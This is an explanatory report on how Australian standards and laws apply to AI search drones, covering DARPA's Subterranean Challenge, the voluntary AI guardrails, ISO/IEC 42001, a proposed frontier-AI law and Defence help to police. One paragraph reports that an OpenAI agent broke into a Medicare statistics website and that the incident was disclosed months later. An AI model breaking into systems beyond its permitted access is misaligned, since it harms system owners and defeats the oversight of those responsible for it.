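The Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, is a better model for autonomous search. In the 2021 final, robots had an hour to find 40 objects, including heated dummies, in an underground course their teams had never seen. A find counted only if the robots identified the object correctly and reported its location to within 5 metres. A team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tied for first with 23 points and lost on a tie-break. This kind of test measures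 the outcome rescuers want, but it is expensive, and one run on one course gives little evidence of how often a robot would fail.

### Voluntary standards for the companies that supply them

Much of the software in these machines comes from private companies, for which AI standards are still voluntary. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) aimed to give businesses one consistent practice. The Conversation's *How Australia’s new AI ‘guardrails’ can clean up the messy market* explains that the standard has ten "guardrails", mostly about accountability, transparency, records and human oversight. The government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI the day it released the standard, but did not enact them. Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia’s AI Future* notes that neither the standard nor the October 2025 guidance, which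 has six practices, is binding.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, is more useful in a contract because an outside auditor can certify a company against it. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits a company uses to manage its AI work. Queensland's workplace safety regulator promotes the standard, according to Allens' *Applying WHS principles to the regulation of AI in the workplace* (2025).

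The certificate covers the company's management, not its product. One certified supplier's detector could find 90 per cent of people under trees and another's only 40 per cent. The certificate does give the buyer some confidence that the supplier records its failures and will act on them, which is useful if the network changes every few months.

### The proposed standards law

The government plans to make some AI standards mandatory. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, outlined its approach in Sydney on 8 October 2026. He argued that voluntary codes tend to be too weak when companies face competitive pressure, and that detailed rules go out of date with each generation of models, according to iXBT's *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026), a Russian news report on the speech. Under this approach, the state would set a standard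 for a company's safety process, and the company would have to find, test, report and manage its own risks. Charlton compared this with workplace safety, banking supervision and parts of aviation safety.

This is the goal-based approach behind safety cases, so it depends equally on regulators who can judge the arguments. Charlton gave no draft text, start date or requirements for particular kinds of model.

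The plan became firmer on 10 November, after an inquiry into an OpenAI agent that had broken into a Medicare statistics website in June. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The government now proposes a regulator with power to impose "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists security controls, independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting among the main duties. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the evaluations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the Australian Computer Society asked where the people capable of such testing would come from. Defence has the same shortage and may compete for the same specialists.

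The November proposals cover only companies that make the most advanced, or "frontier", models. The bushwalker drone's network is tiny by comparison and would almost certainly fall outside them. The proposals might apply indirectly if police used a frontier model to plan the search, but the government hasn't yet defined which models count as frontier.

### When Defence helps a civil search

Suppose the search for the bushwalker runs into a third day and NSW Police ask Defence for a drone with a better camera. Defence calls such help Defence Assistance to the Civil Community. In an emergency, a local commander can provide it from the unit's own resources to save life, but larger or longer tasks need approval from higher up. The police stay in charge of the search, and Defence keeps command of its own people.

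The two drones could then fly over the same valley, the Defence drone under DASA's rules and the police drone under CASA's. DASA lets a 1-kilogram drone fly 15 metres from volunteers who have been briefed, half the distance that CASA's standard conditions require. The volunteers can't be expected to know which drone is which. Using the larger distance for both would be simple and would barely hinder the search.

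Defence is exempt from the federal AI policy and follows its own, while the NSW policy binds state agencies. If a Defence network marks a possible person and a police officer decides to ignore the mark, it isn't clear under these rules whether the police have "used" AI that they should have registered. The police principles make forces accountable for systems they obtain from outside vendors. Defence isn't a vendor, but the same reasoning ought to apply because the officer chooses where to search.

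The evidence for the system may not apply to the search either. A military detector may have been trained to find vehicles, or people who are standing and moving, while the bushwalker may be lying still under a bush. Defence would be using the system outside its operating conditions at short notice, with a life at stake. Sending the drone could still be right, provided the coordinator knows that a search that detects nobody is very weak evidence that nobody is there.

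Section 123AA of the *Defence Act 1903* can protect ADF members and other Defence personnel from civil and criminal liability for what they do in good faith while helping in an emergency. Parliament added it in 2020, after the ADF's large deployment to the Black Summer bushfires. Because the section protects individuals, the Commonwealth probably keeps its own duty to ensure the safety of the volunteers discussed below so far as is reasonably practicable (SFARP).

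In a siege, by contrast, the Governor-General can call out the ADF on ministers' advice to help police deal with violence, under Part IIIAAA of the same Act, which also limits when soldiers may use force. A drone that marks people for a rescue team could mark them for an armed team with the same software and the same error rate. An approval for the search should therefore name the task as well as the machine, so that using the drone in a siege requires a new assessment and legal advice.
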